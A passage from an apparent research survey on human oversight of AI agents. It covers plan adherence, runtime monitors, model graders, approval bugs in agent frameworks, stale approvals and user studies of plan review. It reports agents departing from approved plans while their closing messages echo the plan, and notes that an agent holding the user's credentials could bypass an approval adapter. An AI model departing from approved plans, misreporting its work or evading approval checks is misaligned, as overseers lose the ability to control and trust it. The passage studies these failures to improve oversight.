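Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied real work instead of benchmarks, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers ran coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a record of actions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. Agents may have departed from their plans more than this figure shows, because the comparison sorts planned steps and actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing. A plan to edit one file would therefore match an edit to a different file.

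They also compared the plans and actions with the agents' closing messages. The message tended to match the actions when a run followed its plan, but the further a run departed from its plan, the more closely the message resembled the plan. A developer who approved the plan and read only the closing message could easily have missed the departure. This doesn't mean that the agents meant to hide anything or that they misreported the outcome.

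Some users notice and object when an agent departs from its plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 accounts of agent failures from Reddit posts. In 763 of them (11.5%), the agent had departed from the expected course of work, for instance from a plan it had agreed with the user. The paper paraphrases one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Only 35 accounts described the opposite failure, in which an agent did not adapt when circumstances changed. Neither figure shows how often these failures happen, since people post about what annoys them, and an agent that sticks to an outdated plan may annoy them less than one that ignores a good plan.

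### Whether stricter adherence improves results

Agents that follow the plan tend to succeed more often, but the relation varies by model. In *From Plan to Action*, successful runs were significantly more compliant than failed runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini were not statistically significant, and for GPT-5 mini the failed runs were more compliant. *From Plan to Action* attributes this to GPT-5 mini following the plan more closely on harder bugs, which it is also more likely to get wrong. Comparing successful and failed runs can't separate the effect of compliance from the effect of difficulty.

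Changing the plan is a better test. All four models solved fewer tasks without a plan, and all four solved more when the harness repeated the plan every five steps. But an incomplete plan was worse than no plan. Each model also solved some tasks only without a plan, and did so consistently for between 4 and 16 of them. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan required a reproduction test, and the model wrote a wrong one, then kept patching the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might also have remembered the fix from its training data. They conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

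The experiments by Oota and colleagues allow a more direct comparison between holding an agent to a fixed plan and letting it revise the plan. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-V4.

| Benchmark | Runs that kept the declared structure, plan as text only | Success, plan as text only | Success, software enforces a fixed plan | Success, software lets the agent revise as it goes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
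| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 44.6% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 25.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 67.9% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |

For this model, revising the plan worked better than keeping it fixed on every benchmark, but the difference was large only on the household tasks. For the other two models, the fixed plan did better in five of eight comparisons. Enforcement helped on three benchmarks and hurt on WebArena, where the agent had followed its plans most often without enforcement. The plans also differed between conditions, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement.

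The study's headline gain, from 48% to 92% on the household tasks, came from a different method, in which the agent carried out several competing plans, each from a fresh start, and a model picked the best result. Repetition explains only part of the gain, since three ordinary runs with the same selection reached 53%. An agent working on a company's live records can't try three plans and keep the best one, and it is unclear what a person would be approving if it could.

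A monitor can also enforce parts of a plan during a run. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, which checks each proposed action before the harness executes it. Fixed rules block an action if the agent is stuck in a loop or about to skip a phase, for example by submitting an untested patch. For milder problems, such as a long search through the code, LivePlan lets the action proceed. In both cases the agent gets advice, sometimes from a stronger model. After five blocked actions in a row, the monitor lets the next one through.

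LivePlan raised success rates for all three models tested on both benchmarks, by 5 to 15.2 percentage points. Adherence to the plan can't explain all of the improvement, because the monitor also broke loops and the stronger model supplied ideas. When standard messages replaced the stronger model, the gains on the harder benchmark fell from 5–15 points to 2–6. Some useful advice lowered phase fidelity because it called for tests that weren't in the plan.

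The same experiments suggest that following a plan can hurt an agent's performance. In a rival method called SAGE, a stronger model reads an earlier run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. Success fell for two of the three models. In one case, the new plan called for work in a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file. It had solved the same task under the standard plan.

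A middle course is to repair the plan, keeping as much of it as possible. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) cites travel-planning experiments in which repair preserved 86–92% of the itinerary, compared with 57–65% for replanning. One form of repair matched or beat replanning in most conditions. Replanning did better only when several disruptions occurred together and the strongest model did the replanning. An approver can also review a few changed lines more easily than a new plan, though even a small change can be important.

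### Models as graders

Counting phases takes little effort and is repeatable, but it doesn't capture what the steps mean. A language model can read a plan and judge whether an action fits it, so several studies use one as a grader, though the evidence on its reliability is mixed.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that compares an agent's goal, plan and actions, with a separate model grader for each kind of fault. On 59 test runs of a research agent, the grader for plan adherence caught 89% of the adherence errors that human annotators had marked. Only 52% of the errors it flagged were ones the annotators had marked, but Jia and colleagues point out that the annotators had missed some real errors, so the true share is probably higher. On a three-point scale, the grader matched human scores in 86% of runs, and its scores were fairly consistent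 when it graded the same run repeatedly (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Like Oota and colleagues, they judge an agent that has replanned against its new steps. They couldn't use the adherence grader on the two other agents in their study because the records contained no explicit plan.

A grader with many false alarms can still be useful if a person checks what it flags, but leniency is a more serious fault for oversight. In a related task, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check whether the action record supported claims in the agents' closing messages. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67% and a human coder accepted 36%, and the researchers stopped relying on the model's verdicts.

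LivePlan raises a different objection, that a model asked both to diagnose a run and to advise on it has an incentive to find a problem. On the harder benchmark, a model that reviewed the run every five steps turned 44 previously successful attempts into failures across the three models, compared with 11 for the rule-based monitor. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since agents vary from run to run, but the difference is large.

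Human graders are an uncertain standard too. When two people judged 100 of the household runs for Oota and colleagues, they agreed on whether the agent had kept the plan's structure in 71% of cases. Corrected for chance agreement, that is a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rule-based checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Because people disagreed this often about short plans for tasks such as moving a pillow to a sofa, adherence percentages for office work deserve some caution.

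### Whether the approver would have agreed

None of these studies had a person decide, when the agent departed from its plan, whether it should go ahead. Most judge a departure by whether the task succeeded, which doesn't show whether a person would have approved it. A benchmark for software repair, for example, checks whether the final code passes certain tests. An agent could pass them after changing a file that the project's owner wanted left alone, or fail them after a detour that the owner would have allowed.

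In the real sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that developers were no more likely to change an agent's code later if the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Perhaps most departures were sensible adjustments that the developers would have approved. But developers can only correct departures they notice, and the closing messages gave them little help in noticing them. Later edits to the code also do not show other effects of a run, such as a command that deleted data.

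A direct test would stop the agent when it is about to leave an approved plan, show the approver the proposed change and the reason for it, and record the answer. Comparing these answers with the agent's choices would show how many departures people accept and which kinds they refuse. The test would also show whether a harness can detect a departure early enough to consult the approver. Detection may be the harder part, because two people reading the complete record often disagreed about whether a departure had occurred.

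## Tests of whether software carries out the approver's decision

When an agent asks the approver about a change of plan, software has to carry out the approver's decision, perhaps hours later and on a different machine from the one that sent the request. In 2026 several research groups tested whether frameworks, the code libraries programmers use to build harnesses, carry out approved work and prevent rejected work from running. Most of the frameworks failed in at least one situation.

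### How a checkpoint pauses and resumes a run

In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, approval of the 212 invoice deletions would go through six steps:

1. The agent proposes the deletion, and the code for that step calls a pause function.
2. LangGraph saves the run's state under an identifier, usually in a database.
3. The run waits for as long as the manager takes to answer.
4. The manager answers, and the application sends the answer to LangGraph with the run's identifier.
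5. LangGraph loads the saved state and passes the answer to the paused step.
6. The programmer's code deletes the records or skips the deletion, and the run continues.

Waiting for a person's answer is the most dependable part of the approval process. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) killed the running program in three frameworks while a request was waiting for a person. The request survived each time, and the approved action ran exactly once after the answer arrived.

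Errors can also occur after the person has answered. If the application sends the answer with a new identifier, LangGraph starts an empty run and leaves the old one waiting. *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* sets out similar rules for Google's Agent Development Kit, where Google still labels the feature experimental. When LangGraph resumes, it also restarts the whole step, so any code before the pause runs again. If the step emails a supplier before asking whether to delete the record, the supplier gets two emails. LangChain advises programmers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

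A crash later in the run can also cause software to repeat finished work. Khan found that LangGraph re-ran a completed task after a crash, although it had already saved the task's result. Another framework, CrewAI, also repeated a finished step, and in one test its saved totals looked as if the step had run only once. If that step had charged a credit card, the customer would have paid twice, and nobody could have told from the saved state.

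One approval can trigger an action several times. Khan had several copies of a program deliver the same answer to one waiting LangGraph request, as might happen if a server resends a message. When 16 copies delivered the answer at once, the action ran 16 times in each of ten repetitions. LangGraph doesn't durably mark an approval as used until the approved step has finished, so a slow step leaves more time for duplicates. Khan's optional add-on prevents this by letting only one copy claim the approval.

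Khan also reopened a saved request after answering yes, and this time answered no. LangGraph followed the earlier yes.

### Two duties that follow from a decision

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, test the whole chain from the model's choice of action to the change in a company's records. They derive two duties from any decision. Refusal safety means that nothing the person denied happens after the decision, even if the agent reverses it later. Authorization completeness means that everything the person approved gets done within a set number of turns, provided that it is still possible and its conditions still hold. They define pending work as

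*P* = *A* \ *done*

where *A* is the set of actions that the person's latest decision authorizes, *done* is the set of actions that evidence shows to be complete, and the backslash means "without".

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent asks to cancel orders 1 and 2, and the person approves the first cancellation but rejects the second. The set of approved actions, *A*, contains only "cancel order 1". The agent hasn't done anything yet, so the set of approved actions still to be done, *P*, is also {cancel order 1}. After the agent cancels that order, *P* is empty, and the agent has met both duties, to do what was approved and nothing else, as long as order 2 remains active. If the person later approves the second cancellation, *A* contains both actions and *P* becomes {cancel order 2}.

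An agent that does nothing would get a perfect score on a test that used only rejections. Deng and colleagues therefore ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with Approve and once with Reject, and judged the outcome by the changes in the business records instead of the agent's own account. A baseline agent that did nothing prevented all 100 denied actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones. A second baseline, which carried out every request, had the opposite result.

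### Approved actions that never ran

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 100 retail cases each. The models completed 96, 100 and 97 of the approved requests, respectively, for a total of 293 out of 300. No model carried out a denied action in any of the 300 rejections. However, a model that carries out up to 3.7% of denied actions could still plausibly carry out none in 100 cases.

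Some of the seven unfinished approvals were plain omissions. In one case, the agent cancelled one order and then asked again about a second that the person had already approved. In another, it lost track of an approved exchange when the conversation moved on before it had finished. But one agent stopped because the exchange would cost a different amount, which many approvers would want to know. Deng and colleagues count all seven as unfinished work but note that a new price may justify asking again.

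GPT-6.1-Sol went from 142 to 150 completions out of 150 when the prompt restated the exact approved action. The whole gain came from three of 30 tasks and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.25). With Claude Haiku 5.5, the same change helped on two tasks and hurt on three.

The frameworks lost more approvals than the models did. To test the frameworks separately, Deng and colleagues kept the model's proposed actions fixed and varied only how the software handled the person's answers. In Google's Agent Development Kit, an agent proposed two cancellations and the person approved both. Both cancellations ran when the application returned the approvals one at a time or in separate replies, but only one ran when it returned them in a single reply. This happened in all three tasks, with all three models. Anyone checking the record of approvals would have found both requests and both approvals.

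CrewAI sometimes failed to run approved steps after it restored a paused workflow. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* describes how a workflow can pause for a person's review and then choose its next step based on the feedback. The failures occurred in workflows with a routing step or with parallel branches that later join. After the pause, the framework still had the approval and the business data but no longer scheduled the approved step. It did not run 336 of 672 approved actions, although it followed all 672 rejections. After Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions ran.

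The repair is strong evidence of what caused the failures. The failure rate of one half is much weaker evidence of how often the fault would occur in practice, because the 672 runs repeat 42 proposed actions in combinations that the researchers chose. A company whose workflows never pause before a join might never see the fault.

Failing to carry out an approved action can do harm even when nothing forbidden happens, because the action may itself be a correction. In the Google tests, the lost approvals were for cancellations, so in a real shop the customer would have received an order that someone had agreed to cancel.

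### Rejected actions that ran anyway

n8n is a tool for building workflows by connecting steps on a canvas, and its users publish many of their workflows. Deng and colleagues selected 100 from an archive of 5,606, looking for approval paths they could interpret. They replayed the part of each workflow after the approval step, once with Approve and once with Reject, and intercepted the outgoing messages so that nothing real happened.

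They had to drop 41 of the 100: 33 because the replay didn't run to the end, two because they failed even with Approve, and six because they gave no fair comparison. Of the remaining 59, 55 withheld the action after Reject and four carried it out. Three of the four never checked the answer before sending a customer reply, queuing a video for production or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" into the status field. Changing the word to "Pending" fixed it.

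All four workflows would pass a check that looked only for an approval step. An agent that writes its own workflow could make the same mistake, and the list of phases wouldn't show the error. The 6.8% failure rate applies to this selection of published workflows and is uncertain even there (95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%). Published workflows may also differ from the ones companies depend on.

A rejection can also arrive too late. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when an agent starts two actions in parallel and one of them has to wait for approval. Suppose the invoice agent asks to delete the duplicates and, in the same step, writes to tell the suppliers that it has deleted them. The deletion waits for the manager, but the letters go out, and rejecting the deletion can't recall them. Khan found this behaviour in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action.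 In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, but none of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the pause is supposed to cover. A programmer may want unrelated branches to keep running while one waits. Khan objects that LangChain's documentation describes the function as pausing the execution of the whole graph. An approver who reads "paused" will probably assume that nothing else is running.

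Stopping the whole run creates a similar problem if an approval request is still open. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes this corner case, in which the request stays on the screen, someone presses Allow, and the step runs after the stop. It recommends withdrawing every open request when a stop takes effect and repeating the test thirty times, because a fault that depends on timing may not appear in a single run.

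### Why staged tests don't give a failure rate

Khan's work on parallel actions includes both staged tests and some attempts to see how often the problem arises. In 1,200 runs with four live models on LangGraph, an action ran during the pause 215 times. The count was 133 of 300 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for a DeepSeek model. Every time a model proposed the parallel pattern, the action ran too early, so the counts differ only because some models proposed it more often than others.

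Khan chose the three tasks because they had produced the pattern in earlier trials. On ordinary customer-service tasks from a benchmark by other researchers, two models proposed 71 batches of actions that included an action needing approval, and none of those batches also included a harmless lookup. However, nine of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained two consequential actions. When Khan designed tasks that called for two independent actions, such as publishing software and announcing it, GPT-4o proposed both at once in all 500 runs. The rate therefore depends on the task and can range from zero to 100%. All of these models are much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may plan differently.

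Khan also searched public bug trackers and found 13 reports of related failures. Five concerned parallel approvals, but none of those described an action that ran while the person was deciding. Such cases may be rare, or people may not notice them because someone who rejects an action has little reason to check whether it already happened.

A staged test can show that a fault exists, and comparison with a repaired copy can show what causes it. Estimating how often the fault affects people would also require knowing at least how many workflows in use have the vulnerable structure, how often agents take the path that triggers the fault, and how often people give the answer that the software mishandles. Deng and colleagues say that their cases, which they selected for risk, do not estimate how common the failures are.

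### Stale approval

An approval is stale if the person gave it properly but the facts, or the person's wishes, have changed by the time the action runs. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated bank transfers in Agno, another framework. In one set of cases, the person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Suppose the account holds $1,000, the reserve is $300 and the transfer is $500, which would leave $500. If another authorized payment of $400 goes through before the run resumes, the transfer would leave only $100 and no longer meet the condition. In the tests, the transfer went ahead in all four such runs with each model.

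In a second set of cases, the person approved a transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer in a message sent as the run resumed. Agno carried out the stored approval before the agent had processed the message, again in all four runs with each model. With two of the models, the newly approved transfer was also sometimes missing. *A* in the formula for pending work should have changed with the person's latest decision, but the framework acted on the old version. Telling an agent in chat to forget a transfer may therefore not cancel an approval that the software has already stored.

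These are four scripted cases, and Deng and colleagues had to adapt the procedure for two of the models, so they show little more than that the fault is possible in this framework. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a similar fault in a single live run on a different system. One session requested approval to change a file. While it waited, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. The first approval then came through. Both approvals were valid and nobody had withdrawn either, but the software checked the user, the file and the permissions without checking the version, so it overwrote the newer text.

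Cancelling an approval whenever anything has changed would also cancel many harmless actions. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. In one of their examples, an agent wants to publish a database snapshot that has passed its checks. The snapshot's version number rises from 17 to 18 if someone updates an audit field, which leaves it fine to publish, but also if the snapshot fails a later check, which makes publishing it a mistake. A rule based only on the version number can't distinguish the two cases.

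They tested several rules on 16 kinds of operation in a real database. One rule blocked the action after any change anywhere, which stopped it in 100% of the harmless cases. Another blocked it when the record's version had changed, which stopped it in 80% of them. A rule that checked the actual conditions, such as whether the snapshot had passed, stopped none of the harmless cases and let through no unsafe action that its conditions covered. But when the researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't mention, the rule missed all five. Someone has to think of the relevant conditions in advance, and the accounts manager would have had the same difficulty foreseeing the duplicates.

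The software has to check the conditions and act in a single operation. When it did these separately, a badly timed change in between led to unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. LangChain's advice to re-read prices, stock levels or policies after a long pause is sensible, but these can still change between the re-reading and the action unless the system that carries out the action also does the checking.

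### Tying an approval to the evidence and the action

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes making approval a condition that software checks immediately before an irreversible action. In its main example, a coding agent proposes a change to a program, and a reviewer reads the change and the test results before approving it. Most systems would store that approval as a click or a line in a log. A log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify the version Alice saw, and nothing forces the software to check it before the next step.

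In their design, the system writes the decision to a ledger, a record that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry includes the evidence on the reviewer's screen. A small program called the commit adapter holds the only credential that can carry out the action, and it acts only if four conditions hold:

1. The run passed through an approval step that counts for this action, on the path it actually took.
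2. The decision rests on the same policy version and the same earlier ledger entries that the system fixed at the start.
3. The item that the action will use is identical to the approved one. The adapter compares hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the contents change.
4. If the system is reusing an earlier decision, the two cases match and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. If an automatic rule replaces the review, the rule's own checks pass.

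If the agent edits one line of the program after the review, the hashes differ and the adapter blocks the change. In the invoice case, an approval of 212 deletions would not cover a list with 213 entries.

These conditions don't cover everything that makes an approval stale. The ledger and the policy stay fixed during the transaction, but other systems can change, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't isolate the run from those changes. The bank transfer would probably pass all four conditions even after the reserve was gone, because the transfer order would be the same. A bank would also need to check the balance at the moment of payment, using the kind of check Zheng and colleagues tested.

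The tests of the design are modest. A program that checks whether every path includes the required approval correctly sorted all 999 artificial plans, including plans with a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval or an approval on only some paths. The researchers then rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance. In all 252,386 cases where the original item was available, its hash came out the same. This shows that software can reconstruct what the record refers to, but not that the adapter would stop a determined agent.

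They also used the past decisions to estimate how many reviews a company could skip by reusing earlier answers to identical cases or by adding automatic rules. A disagreement means that the reused answer or automatic rule gave a different result from the actual review.

| Past decisions | Number | Reviews skipped by reuse | Disagreements, as a share of all decisions | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreements, as a share of all decisions |
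| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Code review | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translation | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

In translation, the added rule let short passages on low-risk subjects through without review if they passed some automatic checks. It removed another 8.2% of reviews but added disagreements equal to 5.2% of all decisions, so about 63% of the reviews it removed would have ended differently. Many of these differences may have been stylistic. The ledger showed which rule was responsible, which an ordinary log might not have done. For the writing suggestions, identical situations came up often and people answered them differently, which suggests that reusing a decision is risky even when nothing on record has changed.

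The design depends on keeping the credential away from the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. They leave preventing this to whoever installs the system. The design handles only one decision-maker per approval, and a valid record doesn't mean that the reviewer decided well. Nobody has yet compared the design with an approval process that a company uses.

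### Checking the result before it becomes permanent

An action can match its approval exactly and still have effects that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The approval covers only that change, but the database creates a notification whenever an invoice changes status, so the command succeeds and makes two changes.

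EffectMatch asks for approval of a list of resulting changes. The approval can be used once, and only for the current state of the task and the current version of the plan. If the company blocks the supplier after the approval, the approval lapses. The system then makes the change provisionally and compares everything that changed with the list. If the two differ, it undoes all the changes and stops any later steps that depend on them. This could have helped in the invoice migration if the system had also been monitoring the old accounting system. The approved list would have contained new entries in one system and no deletions in the other, so the 212 deletions would have stopped the run.

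On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct run through and blocked every incorrect change that the researchers tried. But it works only where it can observe or block every way an action might make a lasting change, and the database version requires a restricted setup. Someone also has to write the list of expected changes, which is more work than approving three lines of prose. Some actions can't be made provisional. If an agent sends a payment to an outside bank and the reply gets lost, Zhang and colleagues' method can only halt the dependent steps until someone establishes whether the money has left.

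## Experiments in which people review plans and intermediate progress

An approver can make a bad decision even when software carries it out exactly. Experiments with human participants can test for this, because the researchers know which plans contain a fault and can count how many people notice it.

### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people from an online panel worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved. About half of the participants could edit the agent's plan before the run, and the others had to accept it as written. In each half, some approved every action as it came up, while the rest let the agent run unattended. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

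Participants with editing rights could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who supervised the run saw each proposed action with its details filled in. They could let it proceed, send the agent feedback or specify a different action. The software turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action, and a tutorial explained how this affected the plan's format.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models, so its error rates are out of date. The participants' judgements are less dated, because He and colleagues chose three tasks for which the agent had written a flawed plan and three for which it had written a correct one, then tested how people responded to each. A current model would write flawed plans less often, but people might not find them any easier to spot.

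Each participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues scored the plans from 1 to 5 and counted trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. The table gives ranges across the four groups for trust and across the two editing groups for edited plans.

| Task | The agent's plan | Participants with calibrated trust | Plan score before editing | Plan score after editing | Correct results, no human involvement | Correct results, editing and step approval |
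| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 11–27% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 11–21% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Unneeded last step | 3–10% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 82–90% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
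| Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

A habit of trusting every plan could explain why participants' trust appeared well calibrated on the good plans and poorly calibrated on the flawed ones. Someone with that habit would score 100% on the three good plans and 0% on the three flawed ones, for an average of 50%, which was also the actual average. Since most participants trusted the flawed plans too, the high scores on the good plans are weak evidence that people recognized good plans.

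The measure counts participants as miscalibrated if they trusted the plan for the credit card task, even though their prediction was reasonable. He et al. write that the missing card number should keep the agent from completing the task, yet they scored 78% of the unattended runs as correct.

The currency task is better evidence of misplaced trust. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, 80–89% trusted it, but none of their runs succeeded. The customer wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both under one main step, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", which looked sensible. But the software allowed only one action per main step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Spotting the fault required knowing how the software would interpret the plan, and few participants seem to have applied what the tutorial taught them.

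### What editing and step approval changed

Some participants split the overloaded step, which raised success on the currency task from zero to 10–13%. On the alarm task, where the plan was already right, editing lowered success from 89–95% to 75–82%. Edited versions of all three good plans also scored lower on average than the originals.

It isn't clear why people damaged good plans. They deleted steps more often (394 times) than they added them (183) or split them (126), and deleting a step also removed everything listed under it. Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have cut details that the agent needed. The experiment may also have encouraged needless changes by showing people editing buttons and paying them a small bonus for every high-quality plan. Someone using an agent at work has less reason to change a plan that looks fine.

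Step approval couldn't fix the missing step in the currency task. Participants saw a correct proposal to buy euros but no proposal to sell dollars. Even those who noticed the omission couldn't add the step, because the plan was fixed once the run began. In general, approving actions one at a time lets people refuse a wrong action but doesn't prompt them to ask about a missing one.

Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who approved actions reported more effort. Both groups became less confident in the stage they had worked on, but their trust did not become more accurate. Averaged over the six tasks, the agent produced a correct result in 54% of runs without participant involvement and in 56% when participants both edited plans and approved actions.

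### A correct plan and a wrong itinerary

The trip to Japan is the clearest example of a failure that a plan review can't catch. The request named several sights, required a visit to the Nara deer park on 4 October and limited hotels to 10,000 yen a night. The agent planned to draw up itineraries, ask the user to choose one and then book hotels. This plan received the top score, but during the run the agent itself tended to select "route-1" when the request called for "route-2", and then booked hotels for the wrong route.

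Nobody could have found this error by reading the plan, because the routes didn't exist yet. Zhu and Cai write that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level argument error, meaning a wrong value in a tool call. About a third of the runs with a top-rated plan failed. In 49% of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong value, and in almost all the others it failed to produce a valid action. It chose the wrong kind of action in only 2.6%. Current models make fewer of these mistakes, but reviewers still can't see them in a plan.

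This was the only task on which step approval significantly improved the result, raising success from 6% to 23% among participants who couldn't edit the plan and from 3% to 22% among those who could. Yet more than three quarters of the supervised runs still failed, even though participants could correct the route before the agent booked anything. To notice the error, they had to compare the itinerary with a request that contained eleven details. Afterwards, only 28–42% of participants judged correctly whether the result was right.

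The accounts manager's plan had the same limit, because the agent had not yet found the duplicates. With step approval, she would have seen the deletion, but she might well have approved it if she had checked it only as carefully as most participants checked the itinerary.

### Experiments from 2026

Two more recent experiments bear on the same question, with different designs. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies that involved a plan, but those strategies did not help people as much in correcting problematic actions once they were visible.

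This suggests that plan review can prevent some problems without making people better at stopping the others. In the participants' accounts, whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment called for judgement. A step such as "Select route-1" probably looks routine to most people.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 13 people at an industrial research lab repaired agents' plans that could contain errors. Each plan appeared as a graph, with a box for each subtask and arrows for the data passing between them. Ten of the 13 preferred to inspect and clean up the plan before running anything. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change.

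Participants used two versions of the interface, one with only basic editing and one that added tools for merging, splitting or rewriting selected parts of the plan. The added tools reduced effort, but people produced slightly better plans with basic editing alone. Early in a session, which lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, participants examined intermediate results carefully. Later, as they tired, they accepted outputs that looked plausible, and their trust in the model's editing help grew.

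*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* also tests what happens when a person asks the model to revise a plan. The researchers damaged 200 good plans in various ways to produce 1,150 test cases, then gave a model instructions for undoing the damage. On arithmetic problems, the repaired plan led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% when it saw and rewrote just the selected part. Full rewrites also changed an average of up to about 3% of the steps the instruction hadn't targeted, depending on the kind of damage, while partial rewrites left the other steps unchanged.

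Someone who asks for one change and gets back a new plan should reread all of it, because other parts may have changed too. Participants also worried about this, and compared asking for a full rewrite to rolling dice.

### When to ask for confirmation

Checking an agent's work partway through can catch errors that arise after the plan has been reviewed. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often to check. They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and editing an image. Most people checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to diagnose the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from that point.

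The participants often found that the agent's list of activities didn't match its actions. In one run, the list showed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A reviewer who saw only the agent's own account at a checkpoint would have missed the mismatch.

The model treats each part of the pattern as a cost in time. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then

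*T*(*i*, *j*) = *confirm* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*diagnose* + *correct* + *redo* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *V* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. *Diagnose* covers the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*, and *redo* covers those from *m* to *j*. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance that the first error comes at step *m* is *p*^(*m* − *i* − 1) × (1 − *p*). An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest total.

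Suppose a shopping task has eight steps, each of which takes the agent 20 seconds to redo, and the agent makes an error at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, it redoes three steps, which takes 60 seconds. But if the error comes at step 8, the agent redoes one step either way. The extra check then takes some of the user's time, and its only benefit is that the user has fewer steps to search for the error.

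Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedules with 48 people and a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 seconds. As the model predicts, the benefit depended on when the error occurred. Intermediate checks reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check also took less time because participants had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

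The saving would probably be smaller in practice. Every run in the comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and the additional checks would only add time to those. The best schedule also changes quickly as agents improve. For a 16-step task, the model's best schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end if it gets 99% right.

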